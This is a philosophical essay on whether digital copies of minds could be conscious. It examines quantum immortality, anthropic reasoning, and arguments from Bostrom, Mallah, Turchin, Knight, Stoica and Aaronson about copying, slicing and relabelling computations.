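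The series has to stop at the first digital result. Otherwise, a machine would sometimes build a biological Dave from the final state of a program, and he would remember a day in the computer whether or not anyone had experienced it. Even if programs were unconscious, a biological man on the tenth morning would then have a 1 in 512 chance of remembering only biological days, so the ratio would be at most 2.

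### Does the event have to be quantum?

Suppose first that there is only one world and the device tosses an ordinary coin. If U is true, 1,023 series out of 1,024 end with nobody awake, so Dave is very unlikely to wake up from the tenth round in a body. That outcome is just as unlikely if C is true, so he learns nothing about C when it happens.

Many worlds seems to change this. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) notes that some successor then observes each possible sequence of results. The branch with ten biological results, and the Dave in it, are certain to exist, so he can no longer say that anyone waking up was unlikely. If he thinks of himself as a random conscious successor, weighted by branch, he gets a ratio of 1,024 against C.

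But a crowd of volunteers in a single world would give the same result without a quantum event. Suppose 1,024,000 people go through the series with ordinary coins. If U is true, about 1,000 of them are awake at the end, all with ten biological results. If C is true, everyone is awake, and about 1,000 have bodies. A volunteer who treats himself as a random member of those awake gets the same ratio of 1,024. Turchin (2018) makes a related point about survival in *Forever and Again*. He thinks a large enough classical universe would guarantee it as well as a branching one would.

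The many-worlds interpretation therefore guarantees only that there will be survivors. To get evidence from this, Dave must also use SSA with a narrow reference class, which was already the weak point of the clinic's test. *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (Mallah, 2009) gives an example with a wide class. Suppose that 200 people out of 10 billion undergo a procedure with a 50% chance of death. About 100 survive, so the chance that a random person is a survivor is about 100 in 10 billion, whether there is one world or many. A survivor who counts everybody therefore has no new evidence for many worlds. If Dave adds 8 billion bystanders to the class of volunteers, his ratio falls from 1,024 to about 1.0001.

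Even without the bystanders, the ratio is about 1.001 if he gives full weight to the roughly 10,000 mornings he woke up before the experiment. Waking up after ten biological results is then rare among his mornings on either hypothesis.

### Quantum immortality

Turchin says that his prediction about a copy that is not the original depends on many worlds and on quantum immortality, the claim that a person should expect always to find himself in a branch where he survives. *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* (2020) explains this claim by comparing two boxes, each with an observer inside and a gun that fires or stays silent depending on repeated quantum measurements. If the gun points at a target, the observer sees a random mixture of shots and silences. If it points at the observer, then after many trials he is dead in every world but one, and in that world he has experienced only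 silences.

According to Turchin's history of the idea, Hans Moravec, Marchal and Euan Squires each proposed a version of this thought experiment before the physicist Max Tegmark made it well known in 1998. Everett apparently believed something similar but never published it. Tegmark thought the experiment worked only if a real quantum event triggered the death and the victim died too quickly to notice. The one-successor design meets both conditions, since Dave is asleep.

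Mallah rejects the claim and Turchin takes it seriously, but both warn against risking one's life on it. Mallah thinks the danger is exactly as great as it appears. Turchin thinks anyone who survived a suicide attempt would most likely have permanent injuries.

The main objection is that the surviving branch has less weight after each round. A harmless measurement divides a person's weight among branches that all contain him, so the total stays the same, but a lethal one removes some of it. Mallah calls the remaining weight the measure of consciousness and distinguishes it from the probability that a survivor assigns to having survived. After ten rounds with unconscious copies, only 1/1,024 of the original measure is left, but that probability is 1 because it is calculated as a share of what remains.

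Mallah supports this with a case in which the victims take several minutes to die. Some successors would be healthy and others would be dying, and everyone would agree that the experiment had been a terrible idea. Once the dying successors are gone, nothing passes from them to the healthy ones, who are in the same physical state as if the deaths had been instantaneous. So making the deaths instantaneous cannot make the experiment safe.

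Turchin replies that this depends on what a person is. If identity depends only on information, then reducing the weight of that information kills nobody as long as some weight remains. He adds that he is absent from countless branches at every moment, and if each absence were a death, he would be dying millions of times a second. His reply concerns what is worth caring about, but Dave wants to know whether he can use his survival as evidence. That depends on whether he can ignore the weight of branches where nobody is there.

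Under the many-worlds interpretation, the results of ordinary experiments are still evidence, even though every possible result occurs in some branch. Suppose a physicist thinks her mirror is equally likely to let through 10% or 90% of photons. She sends one photon, and it goes through. This would happen in some branch with either mirror, but she should still favour the 90% mirror by 9 to 1. Otherwise she couldn't learn anything about quantum mechanics from experiments, including those that led people to take many worlds seriously.

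Her reasoning treats weights as probabilities, and some dispute that a believer in many worlds is entitled to do that. *Against Many Worlds* (Adlam and Barandes, 2026) argues that, for structural reasons, these probabilities cannot be derived from the interpretation. If this is right, many worlds gives no basis for the 0.001 probability of waking up on Earth, or for the other probabilities used in the Mars test and in quantum immortality.

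Mallah also argues that if everyone survived forever without losing any weight, nearly all experience would belong to people far older than any we know of, so it would be very surprising to find oneself at 40. Tegmark accepted that he "should expect to be the oldest guy on the planet" if the argument for immortality had no flaw. He thought the flaw was that people usually lose awareness gradually. Mallah objects that a mind fading in one branch does not affect the weight of a healthy one in another. His age argument treats a person as a random sample of experience. Supporters of SIA would dispute this, but anyone who uses SSA for the Mars test can hardly object to it.

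### The firing squad

A story by the philosopher John Leslie raises a more general doubt about conditioning on survival. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. Surely the prisoner should suspect that they meant to miss. He could never have observed his own death, but his survival still needs explaining, because it is much more probable if they meant to miss than if they were trying to hit him.

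In *Quantum Immortality*, Miller and Turchin make the issue precise with a puzzle. Before going to sleep, you guess the tenth digit of π, which you don't know. During the night, someone tosses seven quantum coins. You will wake up only if your guess was right or all seven coins land heads.

Suppose 1,000 people try this, guessing at random. About 100 guess correctly and wake up. Of the other 900, about 7 wake up because their coins all land heads. About 100 of the 107 survivors therefore guessed correctly, so a survivor should be about 93% confident that his guess was right.

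A survivor who believes in quantum immortality would treat his waking up as certain whether or not he guessed the digit correctly, because even if he was wrong, he has a successor in the branch with seven heads. He would then see waking up as no evidence about the digit, and would remain 90% confident that he guessed wrong and survived only because of the coins. If all 107 survivors bet that they guessed wrong, 100 of them lose.

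Miller and Turchin worry about a different consequence. Someone who is sure he will wake up, and knows he will then be confident of his guess, should already be confident of it before he goes to sleep. But a random guess at a digit of π is right only 10% of the time. They consider giving up on probability in such cases, or accepting that quantum immortality gives people knowledge of π. They also consider whether future events can affect the present if those events help a person survive, and they think this deserves serious attention because the alternatives are unsatisfactory.

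A simpler solution is to drop the assumption that you are certain to survive. Before going to sleep, you should give yourself about an 11% chance of waking up and a 10% chance of having guessed correctly. If you do wake up, your confidence in your guess rises to 93%, as it would with any other surprising evidence.

The answer to whether programs are conscious is the same in every branch, like the digit of π. In the one-successor design, you are much more likely to wake up at all if digital copies are conscious, so waking up should count as evidence that they are. Finding that you have a biological body then counts as evidence against this by the same factor, so the two updates cancel. Conditioning on survival keeps only the second update.

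An April Fools' paper, *Quantum Suicide in Many-Worlds Implies P=NP* (2026), takes the same step in computer science. For problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, it proposes guessing a solution at random, checking it, and destroying every observer in the universe if it is wrong. Observers survive only in branches where the guess was right, so every survivor sees the computer solve the problem quickly. The joke relies on ignoring the branches without observers, which can make any possible result look certain.

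### The cost of saying no

O'Brien (2025) gives the most careful recent defence of conditioning on survival in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*. He separates whether a person should expect to survive a future experiment from whether someone who has already survived can treat this as evidence for many worlds. Dave's use of his survival raises the second question.

The philosopher David Papineau, who accepts many worlds, answers no to the second question. A survivor learns that *he* survived, which is more specific than learning that somebody did, and many worlds guarantees only that somebody will survive.

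O'Brien thinks this reply is harder to accept than it looks, because philosophers have used the same argument against the idea that a vast number of universes would explain why the laws of ours allow life. They say that other universes may make it likely that *some* universe allows life, but not that *this* one does. If Papineau is right, these critics seem to be right too, but many believers in many worlds would like to keep the explanation. This form of reasoning remains popular. Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, argues that if histories containing life are rare enough, the existence of life is surprising if there is only one history and may be unsurprising if there are many.

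The other problem concerns personal identity. Someone who survives a disaster that kills 99% of those present can compare himself with the other people who were there, but before a quantum event there seems to be only one man. On Parfit's and Sider's accounts, there is no deep fact about which successor he becomes, so afterwards "I" can only refer to the survivor, which makes "I survived" a tautology. Papineau seems to need something like Lewis's account, on which many people share a body before the event and only one of them will live. O'Brien points out that leading defenders of many worlds reject the hidden facts about identity that this would require.

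In Dave's case, the argument supports assigning a probability of 1 to ten biological results if digital copies are unconscious, because he could not have found himself anywhere else. The argument is serious, but there are two reasons to resist it.

Mallah had already given a reason to accept that multiple universes explain life-friendly laws while denying that surviving a lethal experiment is evidence for many worlds. If there is only one universe and its laws probably forbid life, then probably no observers exist. But after a lethal experiment, billions of other observers exist whether or not the experimenter survives. Mallah agrees that surviving many trials would support many worlds if you were the only observer who had ever existed, but this doesn't apply to Dave because he has a sister.

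The π puzzle is the other reason. A survivor can conclude that he probably guessed the digit correctly, because most people in his position did. This inference doesn't require a hidden essence, but he could not make it if he had learned only a tautology.

O'Brien thinks there may be no fact of the matter about whether to expect to survive. He distinguishes "What will happen?" from "In which futures will I find myself?" and sees nothing irrational in caring more about the second question when considering one's own experience. The physicist Sean Carroll replies that the branches where you die are just as real as the others and matter just as much.

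To make his own view more attractive, O'Brien tells a story in which people discover that fusion reactors have been destroying the world, in almost every branch, for over twenty years. The people who remain are terrified at first, but after decades of comfortable life most of them come to expect survival. He takes this as a sign that people could live more easily with a belief in quantum immortality than with its rejection. But only survivors are around to find the belief comfortable, and their comfort does not make it true. The people in his story also begin by asking whether their physics is wrong, and the prisoner in front of the firing squad should likewise ask whether he is wrong about the marksmen.

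### What bystanders see

Turchin writes in his post that the results can be shown to third parties in each branch. Dave's sister can check that he is alive on Earth, but she learns nothing about computationalism from this, because she was going to be there in every branch, whether or not he survived. Her chance of finding him alive was 0.001 whether or not the copy is conscious, so her likelihood ratio is 1. That chance was also the same with one world or many, and with or without quantum immortality.

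The same is true of the one-successor design. In one branch, of weight 1/1,024, Dave's sister hears a man in a body say that computationalism is almost certainly false, and in all the others she hears a program say that it has just proved computationalism true. She could have predicted both statements. *Refuting Strong AI* (2019) quotes Tegmark's admission that someone who kept surviving could convince himself of many worlds but "can never convince anyone else".

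If Dave kept coming back, his sister's best explanation would be a broken machine, not any of these. Turchin suggests that a total survival probability below one in a trillion would be strong evidence for many worlds, since Earth has only about 10 billion people. Four trips through the Mars machine would reach that figure. But if she had initially given a 1 in 1,000 chance that the destroying mechanism was broken, after four trips she should favour a broken machine over a working one by about a billion to one.

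Dave should also suspect that the machine is broken. If some branches contain a broken machine and others a working one, nearly all the weight of his survival is in the branches where it is broken. Someone who thinks he was bound to survive either way loses this reason to suspect a fault.

### Turchin and his readers

Several readers of Turchin's post thought it did not describe a test. One complained that the proposal collected no data and would become empirical only when somebody built and used the machine. Turchin answered that the thought experiment can help us recognise natural events of the same kind, such as the survival of life on Earth for about four billion years despite asteroid impacts and changes of climate. The reader replied that this example lacks the continuity of one individual, which was what the test was about.

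Turchin's other example is sleep. If consciousness ends when a person falls asleep, and quantum immortality keeps him in branches where it continues, he should have terrible insomnia. Turchin wrote that he would know the next day. In the comments, he explained that people do sleep because dreams begin as soon as they drop off, so they never have a last moment of experience. He also suggested that people may find themselves in a world with constant dreaming because it protects them from insomnia. If both sleeplessness and sound sleep fit the theory, neither is strong evidence for it.

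Another reader argued that in almost all branches, by weight, nobody is left on Earth to claim that teleportation fails. Even in the rare branch where a man has stayed on Earth through ten trips, ten people on Mars remember being him and think he is mistaken. This is a good reason not to let the man on Earth decide the matter for everyone, but if the copies are digital, it assumes they are conscious, which is what the test is meant to find out.

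A third reader wrote that there is a traveller with total weight 0.001 on Earth and one with total weight 1 on Mars, and that this is all that happens. Turchin concluded that theories of identity would then be meaningless, so the view that a copy is the original would hold by default. He also argued that any such outside description assumes an observer who persists through time and is never copied, so it cannot be neutral about identity. The reader replied that no such observer is needed, since physicists describe the early universe although nobody was there to see it. That seems right, and it applies to weights too. But the reader's description leaves out whether there is any experience on Mars, which matters for computationalism.

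### Tests that nobody has to die for

In *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses*, Sagona-Stophel (2023) assumes that quantum immortality does not follow from many worlds and treats it as an extra physical law. Under this "no death rule", observers never experience themselves in branches where they are dead. Everyone else would still see quantum outcomes at the usual frequencies, so past experiments do not rule it out. He then asks whether there might be similar laws that a person could test safely.

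His main example is a "redness rule", under which you are less likely to find yourself in branches where you see red. A single photon enters a sealed box and takes one of two paths with equal weight. One path sets off a red light and the other a blue light. Seeing the colour has to be how you first learn the result. Standard quantum mechanics predicts that you will see each colour about half the time. If the rule holds, you will see blue more often.

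If a friend does the experiment instead, she will report equal numbers of red and blue. Hearing her report doesn't make you see red, so the rule does not affect which branch you find yourself in. Even if thousands of volunteers reported ordinary results, the rule might still hold for you. Sagona-Stophel therefore insists that each reader do the experiment personally.

He proposes four experiments:

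- The first uses the red and blue lights.
- In another, a painful shock replaces the red light, in case the world somehow makes very bad experiences less likely.
- A third uses quantum results to choose the numbers on a real lottery ticket, to look for rules that favour outcomes with large consequences.
- The last applies pain before the measurement to see whether it changes the chance of seeing red.

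He recommends about 300 measurements for all but the lottery. If the rule makes one result at least 60% likely, the chance of missing that bias with this many measurements is less than 5%. Detecting a bias that makes a result only 55% likely would take more than 1,500.

These experiments avoid the problem with the Mars machine, because you are alive and watching whichever light comes on. If you saw blue 180 times out of 300, the likelihood ratio between a 60% rule and a fair split would be

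1.2¹⁸⁰ × 0.8¹²⁰ ≈ 420.

The calculation doesn't need to leave out any empty branches. You would still need to rule out a faulty detector, and Sagona-Stophel recommends having a partner calibrate the equipment and repeating any positive result. You would also need some initial credence in the rule, and he admits that redness is an arbitrary choice from infinitely many possibilities. Since no one else's results can count against the rule, there is little to stop people from inventing as many such rules as they like.

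None of the four experiments tests computationalism or even the no death rule. A reader who saw 150 red lights and 150 blue ones could rule out a strong redness rule for himself, but he still wouldn't know whether he could ever find himself on Mars.

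## Arguments that copying refutes computationalism

An operator can run a computer program on two machines at once, restore it from a backup, or encrypt its data and keep it running. No person has ever gone through any of this, but if computationalism is true, all of it could happen to a conscious mind. Some philosophers and physicists think the consequences are so absurd that we can reject computationalism without running a copying experiment. If copying a mind leads to a contradiction, then minds aren't programs.

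Such an argument works only if the strange consequence follows from computationalism itself and is impossible rather than just surprising.

### One headache or two?

Suppose two computers run DigiDave in perfect step, each with its own copy of the same simulated room, and he has a headache. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls the view that there is one headache Unification, and the view that there are two Duplication. He is asking about experiences, not people, so he leaves open whether one person could have two identical experiences at once.

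Bostrom defends Duplication by arguing that Unification has implausible consequences. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain. The universe may well be infinite, in which case chance produces every possible brain state somewhere, and Unification would imply that nobody could ever add pain to the world. It would also imply that a person's brain might stop producing experience because it had begun to repeat the states of a brain in a distant galaxy.

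He also thinks Unification would undermine science. Astronomers have measured the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe some astronomers get 3.1 by mistake, but they are rare, so we can ignore the possibility that ours are among them. On Unification, each precise experience happens only once, however many brains have it. The experience of reading 3.1 would then be as common as the experience of reading 2.7.

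One objection to the moral argument is that a claim isn't usually false just because it would be morally inconvenient. Bostrom replies that the moral consequences may be part of what we mean by saying that there are two experiences, and that without them the question might be purely verbal.

The one explicit defence of Unification that Bostrom had found came from the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains on a table swapping parts bit by bit until each had moved to the other side. You never jump across, but you end up on the other side, so he concluded that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replied that there were two streams of experience throughout, and that it doesn't matter which of them we describe as having moved.

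### A fraction of an experience

If copying adds an experience, the new experience has to begin at some point. Bostrom looks for that point by splitting a computer made of copper wires. He first imagines a plane running lengthwise through every wire, where no current happens to cross. Then he slides a thin layer of insulation into the plane and pulls the two halves apart.

There is one experience at the start and two at the end. Drawing an imaginary plane changes nothing, and moving two separate computers further apart shouldn't matter either, so the second experience must begin when the insulation goes in. Yet no current changes its path at that moment. The insulation only changes what would happen if something blocked the upper half of a wire. Before, the current would have gone round through the lower half, but with the insulation in place it no longer could.

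An engineer could also insulate the parts one at a time. This case isn't especially puzzling. Bostrom thinks it would duplicate the experience in fragments, perhaps the headache before the view of the room, and that each fragment would be complete as soon as it appeared.

It is unclear whether a computer with unreliable parts runs a program if it happens to make no errors. Suppose each logic gate gives the right output with a probability of only 0.99. The chance of completing a million steps without an error is about 1 in 10⁴³⁶⁵, and a mind would need far more steps than that. But if an error-free run happened, the machine would go through exactly the same states as a reliable computer.

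If the gates were nearly perfect, the run surely produced an experience, because no real component is perfect. If each gate had a 50% chance of being right, its output would have nothing to do with its input, and the whole run would be a coincidence. It is hard to believe that experience vanishes at some exact reliability in between. It also can't disappear piece by piece, because all the gates are equally unreliable. Bostrom concludes that the *quantity* of the experience varies while its character stays the same. A machine might produce 0.85 of a headache that feels exactly as bad as a whole one. There is less pain in the sense that one person's headache is less pain than two people's headaches.

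Bostrom assumes computationalism and accepts this result, but someone else could turn it into an objection:

1. If computationalism is true, a conscious program produces experience when a machine runs it.
2. Whether a machine runs a program is a matter of degree.
3. Whether an experience occurs is never a matter of degree.

These are consistent only if an exact level of reliability marks the border. The third premise, which Bostrom rejects, is the weakest. A computationalist who finds 0.85 of a headache unintelligible could say that it is sometimes indeterminate whether an experience occurs, or that the border is exact but nobody can discover it. The problem also arises for biological theories, because neurons are unreliable too. A biological theorist has to say what happens in a brain whose neurons fire in the right pattern by luck.

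A sceptic can use Bostrom's idea of fractional quantities of experience to reply to Chalmers's argument about Joe, the man halfway through having his neurons replaced with chips. Chalmers argued that if Joe's experience were fading, he would be badly wrong about what he feels. But if only the quantity fades, the red stays bright and Joe is right about it for as long as he has any experience at all. As Bostrom says, this weakens one argument for thinking that a silicon brain would be conscious, without showing that it wouldn't be. However, the fractions came from unreliable parts, whereas Joe's chips do exactly what his neurons did, so the sceptic needs some other reason why silicon would reduce the quantity.

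### Slicing a computer in half

A later thought experiment, the Slicing Problem, makes the doubling of experience into a direct objection. It replaces the copper wires with pipes of water, so that a single movement can divide the whole computer:

- A stream of water in a pipe stands for 1, and an empty pipe stands for 0.
- In an AND gate, two jets point at each other. If both are on, they collide, and the water drops into a cup that feeds the output pipe. A single jet shoots past the cup and drains away.
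- Swapping the output pipe and the drain gives an XOR gate, whose output is on when exactly one of its inputs is.
- Sending the output of an AND gate into an XOR gate, along with a stream that is always on, gives a NAND gate, whose output is off only when both inputs are on. With enough NAND gates and memory, one can build any digital computer.
- A cup that siphons itself empty whenever it fills up provides a regular clock signal.

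Each gate has the same shape throughout its thickness, so any layer parallel to its face contains a complete gate. An engineer can therefore add a thin, rigid sheet that slides in at the press of a button and divides every pipe and gate along the direction of flow. With the sheet in place, there are two complete computers, front and back, each running the same program on half the water. Food colouring added to the front one never reaches the back one. Pressing the button again removes the sheet and rejoins the two computers into one.

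If the machine is running DigiDave, anyone who accepts Duplication has to say that there are two headaches after the first press. With more sheets, the engineer can split the halves again. On this view, ten rounds of halving would produce 1,024 headaches with no more water than before, provided that water still flowed properly through such narrow channels.

Unification avoids this only until the two halves start to differ. Suppose the simulated room on one side becomes slightly warmer. If any difference is enough for a second mind, a tiny change creates a whole mind. The same is true if the difference has to reach some threshold, since a tiny change can carry it over. If the second mind instead arrives gradually, there are again fractions of an experience, and it is unclear which half contributes the extra fraction, since each half differs from the other by the same amount.

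Unification also has an ugly moral consequence. If three digital people are suffering in almost the same way and someone adjusts their states until they match, unification implies that only one sufferer is left. This might count as an improvement even if the adjustment made the mildest suffering worse.

The objection to computationalism therefore has the following form:

1. Running the right computation is enough for experience, whatever the hardware.
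2. The sheet turns one run of the computation into two without adding any matter.
3. A whole new experience can't come into existence so cheaply.

The third premise expresses a feeling that experience should obey something like a conservation law. But nobody has found such a law, and an anaesthetist can switch a person's consciousness off and on without changing the mass of the brain. Other things can also multiply without added material. If the ink of a letter soaks through two-ply paper, peeling the layers apart gives two letters with no extra paper. The second headache does depend on extra material already in the computer, because someone had to build it at least twice as thick as necessary.

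A difficulty remains if the water flows so smoothly that none of it was going to cross the middle. The sheet then leaves every drop on its original course, just as Bostrom's insulation leaves every current on its original path. There are two headaches instead of one only because of what the water would have done if somebody had blocked a pipe, yet it is natural to think that the amount of pain should depend on what actually happens.

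However, computationalists already rely on claims about what would have happened. Kanai and Ma, for example, require that disturbing matching components have matching effects. This requirement lets a computationalist say that a giant lookup table isn't conscious, and anyone who accepts it for that purpose can hardly object to it here.

The alternative is to give up the first premise. Integrated information theory doesn't help, since each half of the water computer has the same causal structure as the whole and so should have just as much consciousness. A more promising theory would identify consciousness with the energy and arrangement of a physical field, such as the brain's electromagnetic field. Splitting the field would leave two weaker ones, so the total amount of consciousness wouldn't grow. Some fields might not even have a spare dimension to slice them along.

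Such a theory needs to explain why a brain produces a single, bounded experience, and a field with natural edges might do that. The theory also implies that a thick computer and a thin one would give identical reports about the same headache while differing in how much consciousness they had, so nothing either computer said could be evidence for the theory.

### Copies that cannot signal to each other

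Slicing is supposed to be absurd, but Knight (2020), in *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States*, claims to derive an actual contradiction. His argument has three assumptions:

1. Some physical state is enough to produce Alice's conscious state, and any conscious states it develops into are also Alice's.
2. Someone can re-create that physical state elsewhere, and the copies can go on developing.
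3. Different people can't have the same conscious state, because a conscious state includes whose it is.

Suppose a machine records Alice's state, destroys the original and sends the record to two distant planets. The copies start at places and times between which no light signal could travel. Special relativity then implies that observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which copy started first without any of them being wrong. Chance events soon make the copies diverge, so that one sees a red flash and the other a green flash. What does Alice see? Knight considers the possible answers in turn:

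- She can't see neither flash. If there were only one copy, she would certainly see its flash, and the other copy is too far away to interfere.
- She can't see both flashes, because what she sees on one planet would then depend on what happens on the other, and no signal could reach her in time.
- She can't see just one of them, because nothing could select it. Nature can't choose the copy that started first if there is no fact about which one did.

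Knight concludes that conscious states can't be copied. He argues that because algorithms can be copied, no algorithm can produce a conscious state, and that uploading a mind is probably impossible.

This argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "both". It might mean that someone sees the red flash and the green flash together from a single point of view, which would require a signal faster than light. Or it might mean that one successor sees red, another sees green, and each remembers being Alice, which requires no signal.

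Knight excludes this second meaning by insisting that the copies are all the same Alice and share one stream of experience. So copying conflicts with relativity only if one subject has to be in both places.

Knight expects this objection. Parfit's examples of people who divide rely on the assumption that minds can be copied, and Knight says they therefore can't count against a proof that minds can't be copied. But in his own proof, he assumes that minds *can* be copied and looks for a contradiction. Under that assumption, dividing is one of the things that might happen to Alice, so he has to show that it is contradictory too.

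He also argues that science would make no sense without lasting identity, because the scientist who designs an experiment must be the same person who reads the result. But a scientist seems to need only a memory of designing the experiment and a single, unbroken past, and each of Alice's successors would have both.

Knight's last defence is that identity is irrelevant. If nothing physical carries Alice's identity to the copies, then *her* conscious states can't be copied, which is the conclusion he wanted. That is true in his sense of "conscious states", but it no longer counts against computationalism. Suppose a program produces a new conscious person every time it runs, and all these people have the same kind of experience. The program produces consciousness every time, even though no conscious state in Knight's sense occurs twice. DigiDave could likewise be conscious and be someone else.

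Relativity does cause trouble for a different view someone might hold, that only the first copy to start is Alice. In Knight's case there may be no first copy, so that rule fails.

Knight also gives a version in which the second copy starts long after the first. He says that both copies begin in the same conscious state, including the same feeling of "now", so Alice must experience the two beginnings as simultaneous. What she experiences during the first run would then depend on events that haven't happened yet. This version has the same flaw, and it also mistakes having the same feeling of "now" for having it at the same time. Two people living a century apart can each feel that it is now noon, but their experiences aren't simultaneous.

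An earlier paper, *Killing Science Fiction* (Knight 2019), argues that nobody can reproduce a physical state just by copying where its particles are now, because the state also contains a record of its past. Knight reasons that a measurement leaves a lasting trace, so if an experiment could give result A or result B, the physical states that follow A must always differ from those that follow B. If they ever became the same, no trace of the result would be left, and Knight would say that no measurement had happened. From this he tries to prove that every conscious state has only one possible history leading to it from an earlier conscious state.

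A computationalist can agree that the complete physical state keeps such a record but deny that consciousness depends on all of it. A calculator that displays 5 might have added 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. The heat it gave off may differ in the two cases, but this doesn't affect what it computes next. The argument also assumes, as the later one does, that a true copy of Alice's physical state would be Alice herself.

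### How many minds does one machine run?

In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, Stoica (2023) argues that if minds are computations, a single machine runs an enormous number of them, even without a second computer or a sheet.

His simplest example is a device with two inputs and one output, each of which can be up or down. The output is up only when both inputs are up. If "up" means true, the device computes AND, since the output is true only when both inputs are. If "up" means false, the same device computes OR, since the output is true whenever either input is. Stoica thinks that neither reading is more correct.

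He then proves a much more general result, that someone can interpret a computer's run for one input as its run for any other. The proof assumes that the computer stores its input and has a clock, so it never returns to an earlier state. With n bits of input, there are 2ⁿ possible histories, and no two share a state. If we swap the labels on two histories, so that each state in either history stands for the state at the same time in the other, the relabelled states still follow one another according to the program's rules.

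To demonstrate this, Stoica wrote a program about dividing three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin fairly between two people. The program checks only one division, in which one person gets everything, and finds a difference of 60 cents. A mathematical transformation then converts this result into the correct result for any other division, such as 5 + 25 against 5 + 5 + 10 + 10, where the difference is zero. Stoica takes this to show that the program had computed every division at once, in encrypted form.

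The transformation subtracts the old difference and adds the new one. This requires the value of every coin and the new division, which is enough to work out the answer from scratch, so the demonstration is less impressive than it first appears. Stoica concedes that the transformation is equivalent to undoing the first calculation and doing another. He says this doesn't matter because the decoder applies the transformation in one step, but the decoder still seems to be doing the calculation.

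### Why our thoughts make sense

Suppose that Stoica is right anyway, and every relabelling counts equally. If your mind is a computation, your brain also runs countless other minds. Minds with many contradictory beliefs, such as that they live on the tenth floor of a one-storey house or that their father is their daughter, vastly outnumber minds with few. Yet you find that your own beliefs are reasonably consistent.

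Stoica turns this into a calculation. Let p be your initial credence that the mind is a computation, and let ε be the probability that a random mind among those in your brain is consistent. If the mind is not a computation, he sets the probability of being consistent at 1. After you notice that your beliefs are consistent, your credence that the mind is a computation becomes

εp / (εp + 1 − p).

Stoica gives no exact value for ε, but he thinks it is exponentially small. If ε were 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and your initial credence in computationalism were 1/2, it would fall to about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Even if your initial doubt about computationalism were as small as ε, your credence would fall to about 1/2.

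Stoica says you can apply this argument only to yourself. Other people will also tell you that their thoughts make sense, but you would hear only from minds orderly enough to hold a conversation. He also admits that a consistent program could follow the same reasoning and conclude, wrongly on his view, that it wasn't a program.

The calculation treats you as a random sample from the minds in your brain, so it depends on the self-sampling assumption, as Dave's test did. Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption would instead count the minds that have your evidence. There is at least one such mind if the mind is a computation and exactly one if it isn't, so finding that you are consistent doesn't support Stoica's conclusion.

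A computationalist who does accept the self-sampling assumption has to question whether every relabelling counts. As Stoica reports, Chalmers requires the parts of a computation and the causal connections between them to match those of the machine. An ordinary chip running DigiDave might meet this condition, since one region of memory stores the state of one simulated neuron and affects the regions for its neighbours. In one of Stoica's relabelled minds, a single "neuron" might correspond to a complicated function of every bit in the computer, so no part of the machine needs to play that neuron's role.

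Stoica objects that computer science has no such condition and couldn't work with one. A universal computer can imitate machines whose parts are unlike its own, so it must be able to represent one of their parts by an arbitrary pattern of its own. He adds that, with enough effort, one can find such a pattern for any relabelling. Chalmers himself accepts that one system can implement more than one computation.

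This shows that "computation" in computationalism has to mean something narrower than it does in a computer science textbook. It doesn't show that the narrower idea is incoherent, and Kanai and Ma's definition was already narrower. Stoica is right that nobody has proved that stricter conditions would leave exactly one mind per brain. But computationalism could allow more than one, as long as the confused minds didn't overwhelmingly outnumber the orderly ones.

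The narrower idea faces a difficulty, though. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting them. Aaronson's *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* describes a thought experiment, credited to his former student Andy Drucker, in which someone encrypts a simulation of your brain this way and hides the only key in another galaxy. To anyone without the key, the computer appears to turn random strings into other random strings, and it is unclear whether it is producing your consciousness.

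If the parts of the computation have to show up as parts of the machine, perhaps the machine isn't running your mind, even though its owner could decode the results and talk to you. Computationalists can disagree about this case. But they can't plausibly accept every relabelling, because then a clinic's billing computer might already be running DigiDave before the clinic switched him on. Stoica's argument is a good reason to reject the version of computationalism that accepts every relabelling, but it doesn't refute the stricter version.

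### Perhaps only uncopyable things are conscious

Aaronson goes through many such puzzles in the same talk, then suggests a way to get rid of them all. Perhaps performing the right computation is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. A conscious system might also have to amplify microscopic fluctuations irreversibly into large-scale records. If those fluctuations depend on the exact quantum states of the system's particles, the system might be physically impossible to copy.

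The reason is the no-cloning theorem, which says that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof is short. A quantum bit can be in the state |0⟩, in the state |1⟩ or in a superposition, which is a combination of the two. Suppose a machine copies both basic states correctly, so it turns |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that the machine's effect on a combination is the same combination of its separate effects. If it receives (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, it must therefore produce

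(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2.

But two genuine copies of the original would be

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/2 = (|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/2.

These states differ, since the two bits always match when measured in the first state but disagree half the time in the second. Measuring the original before copying doesn't help, because the measurement gives only one result and usually changes the state. The theorem does allow copying an ordinary file, whose bits are each definitely 0 or 1, and preparing a *known* quantum state any number of times.

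So the theorem makes a mind uncopyable only if the mind depends on unknown quantum details. Aaronson asks whether the brain has what he calls a clean digital abstraction layer. This is a larger-scale description that an outsider can obtain without destroying the system, and that predicts the system's behaviour extremely well, apart from random noise with known statistics. He doesn't claim that the brain is a quantum computer, and he sees no evidence that it processes information non-classically.

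A Geiger counter has such a layer because, although its clicks are unpredictable, a second counter will produce clicks with the same statistics. An ordinary computer also has one. Nobody knows whether a brain does, because predicting Dave might require details inside each neuron that no scanner could record without destroying the neuron.

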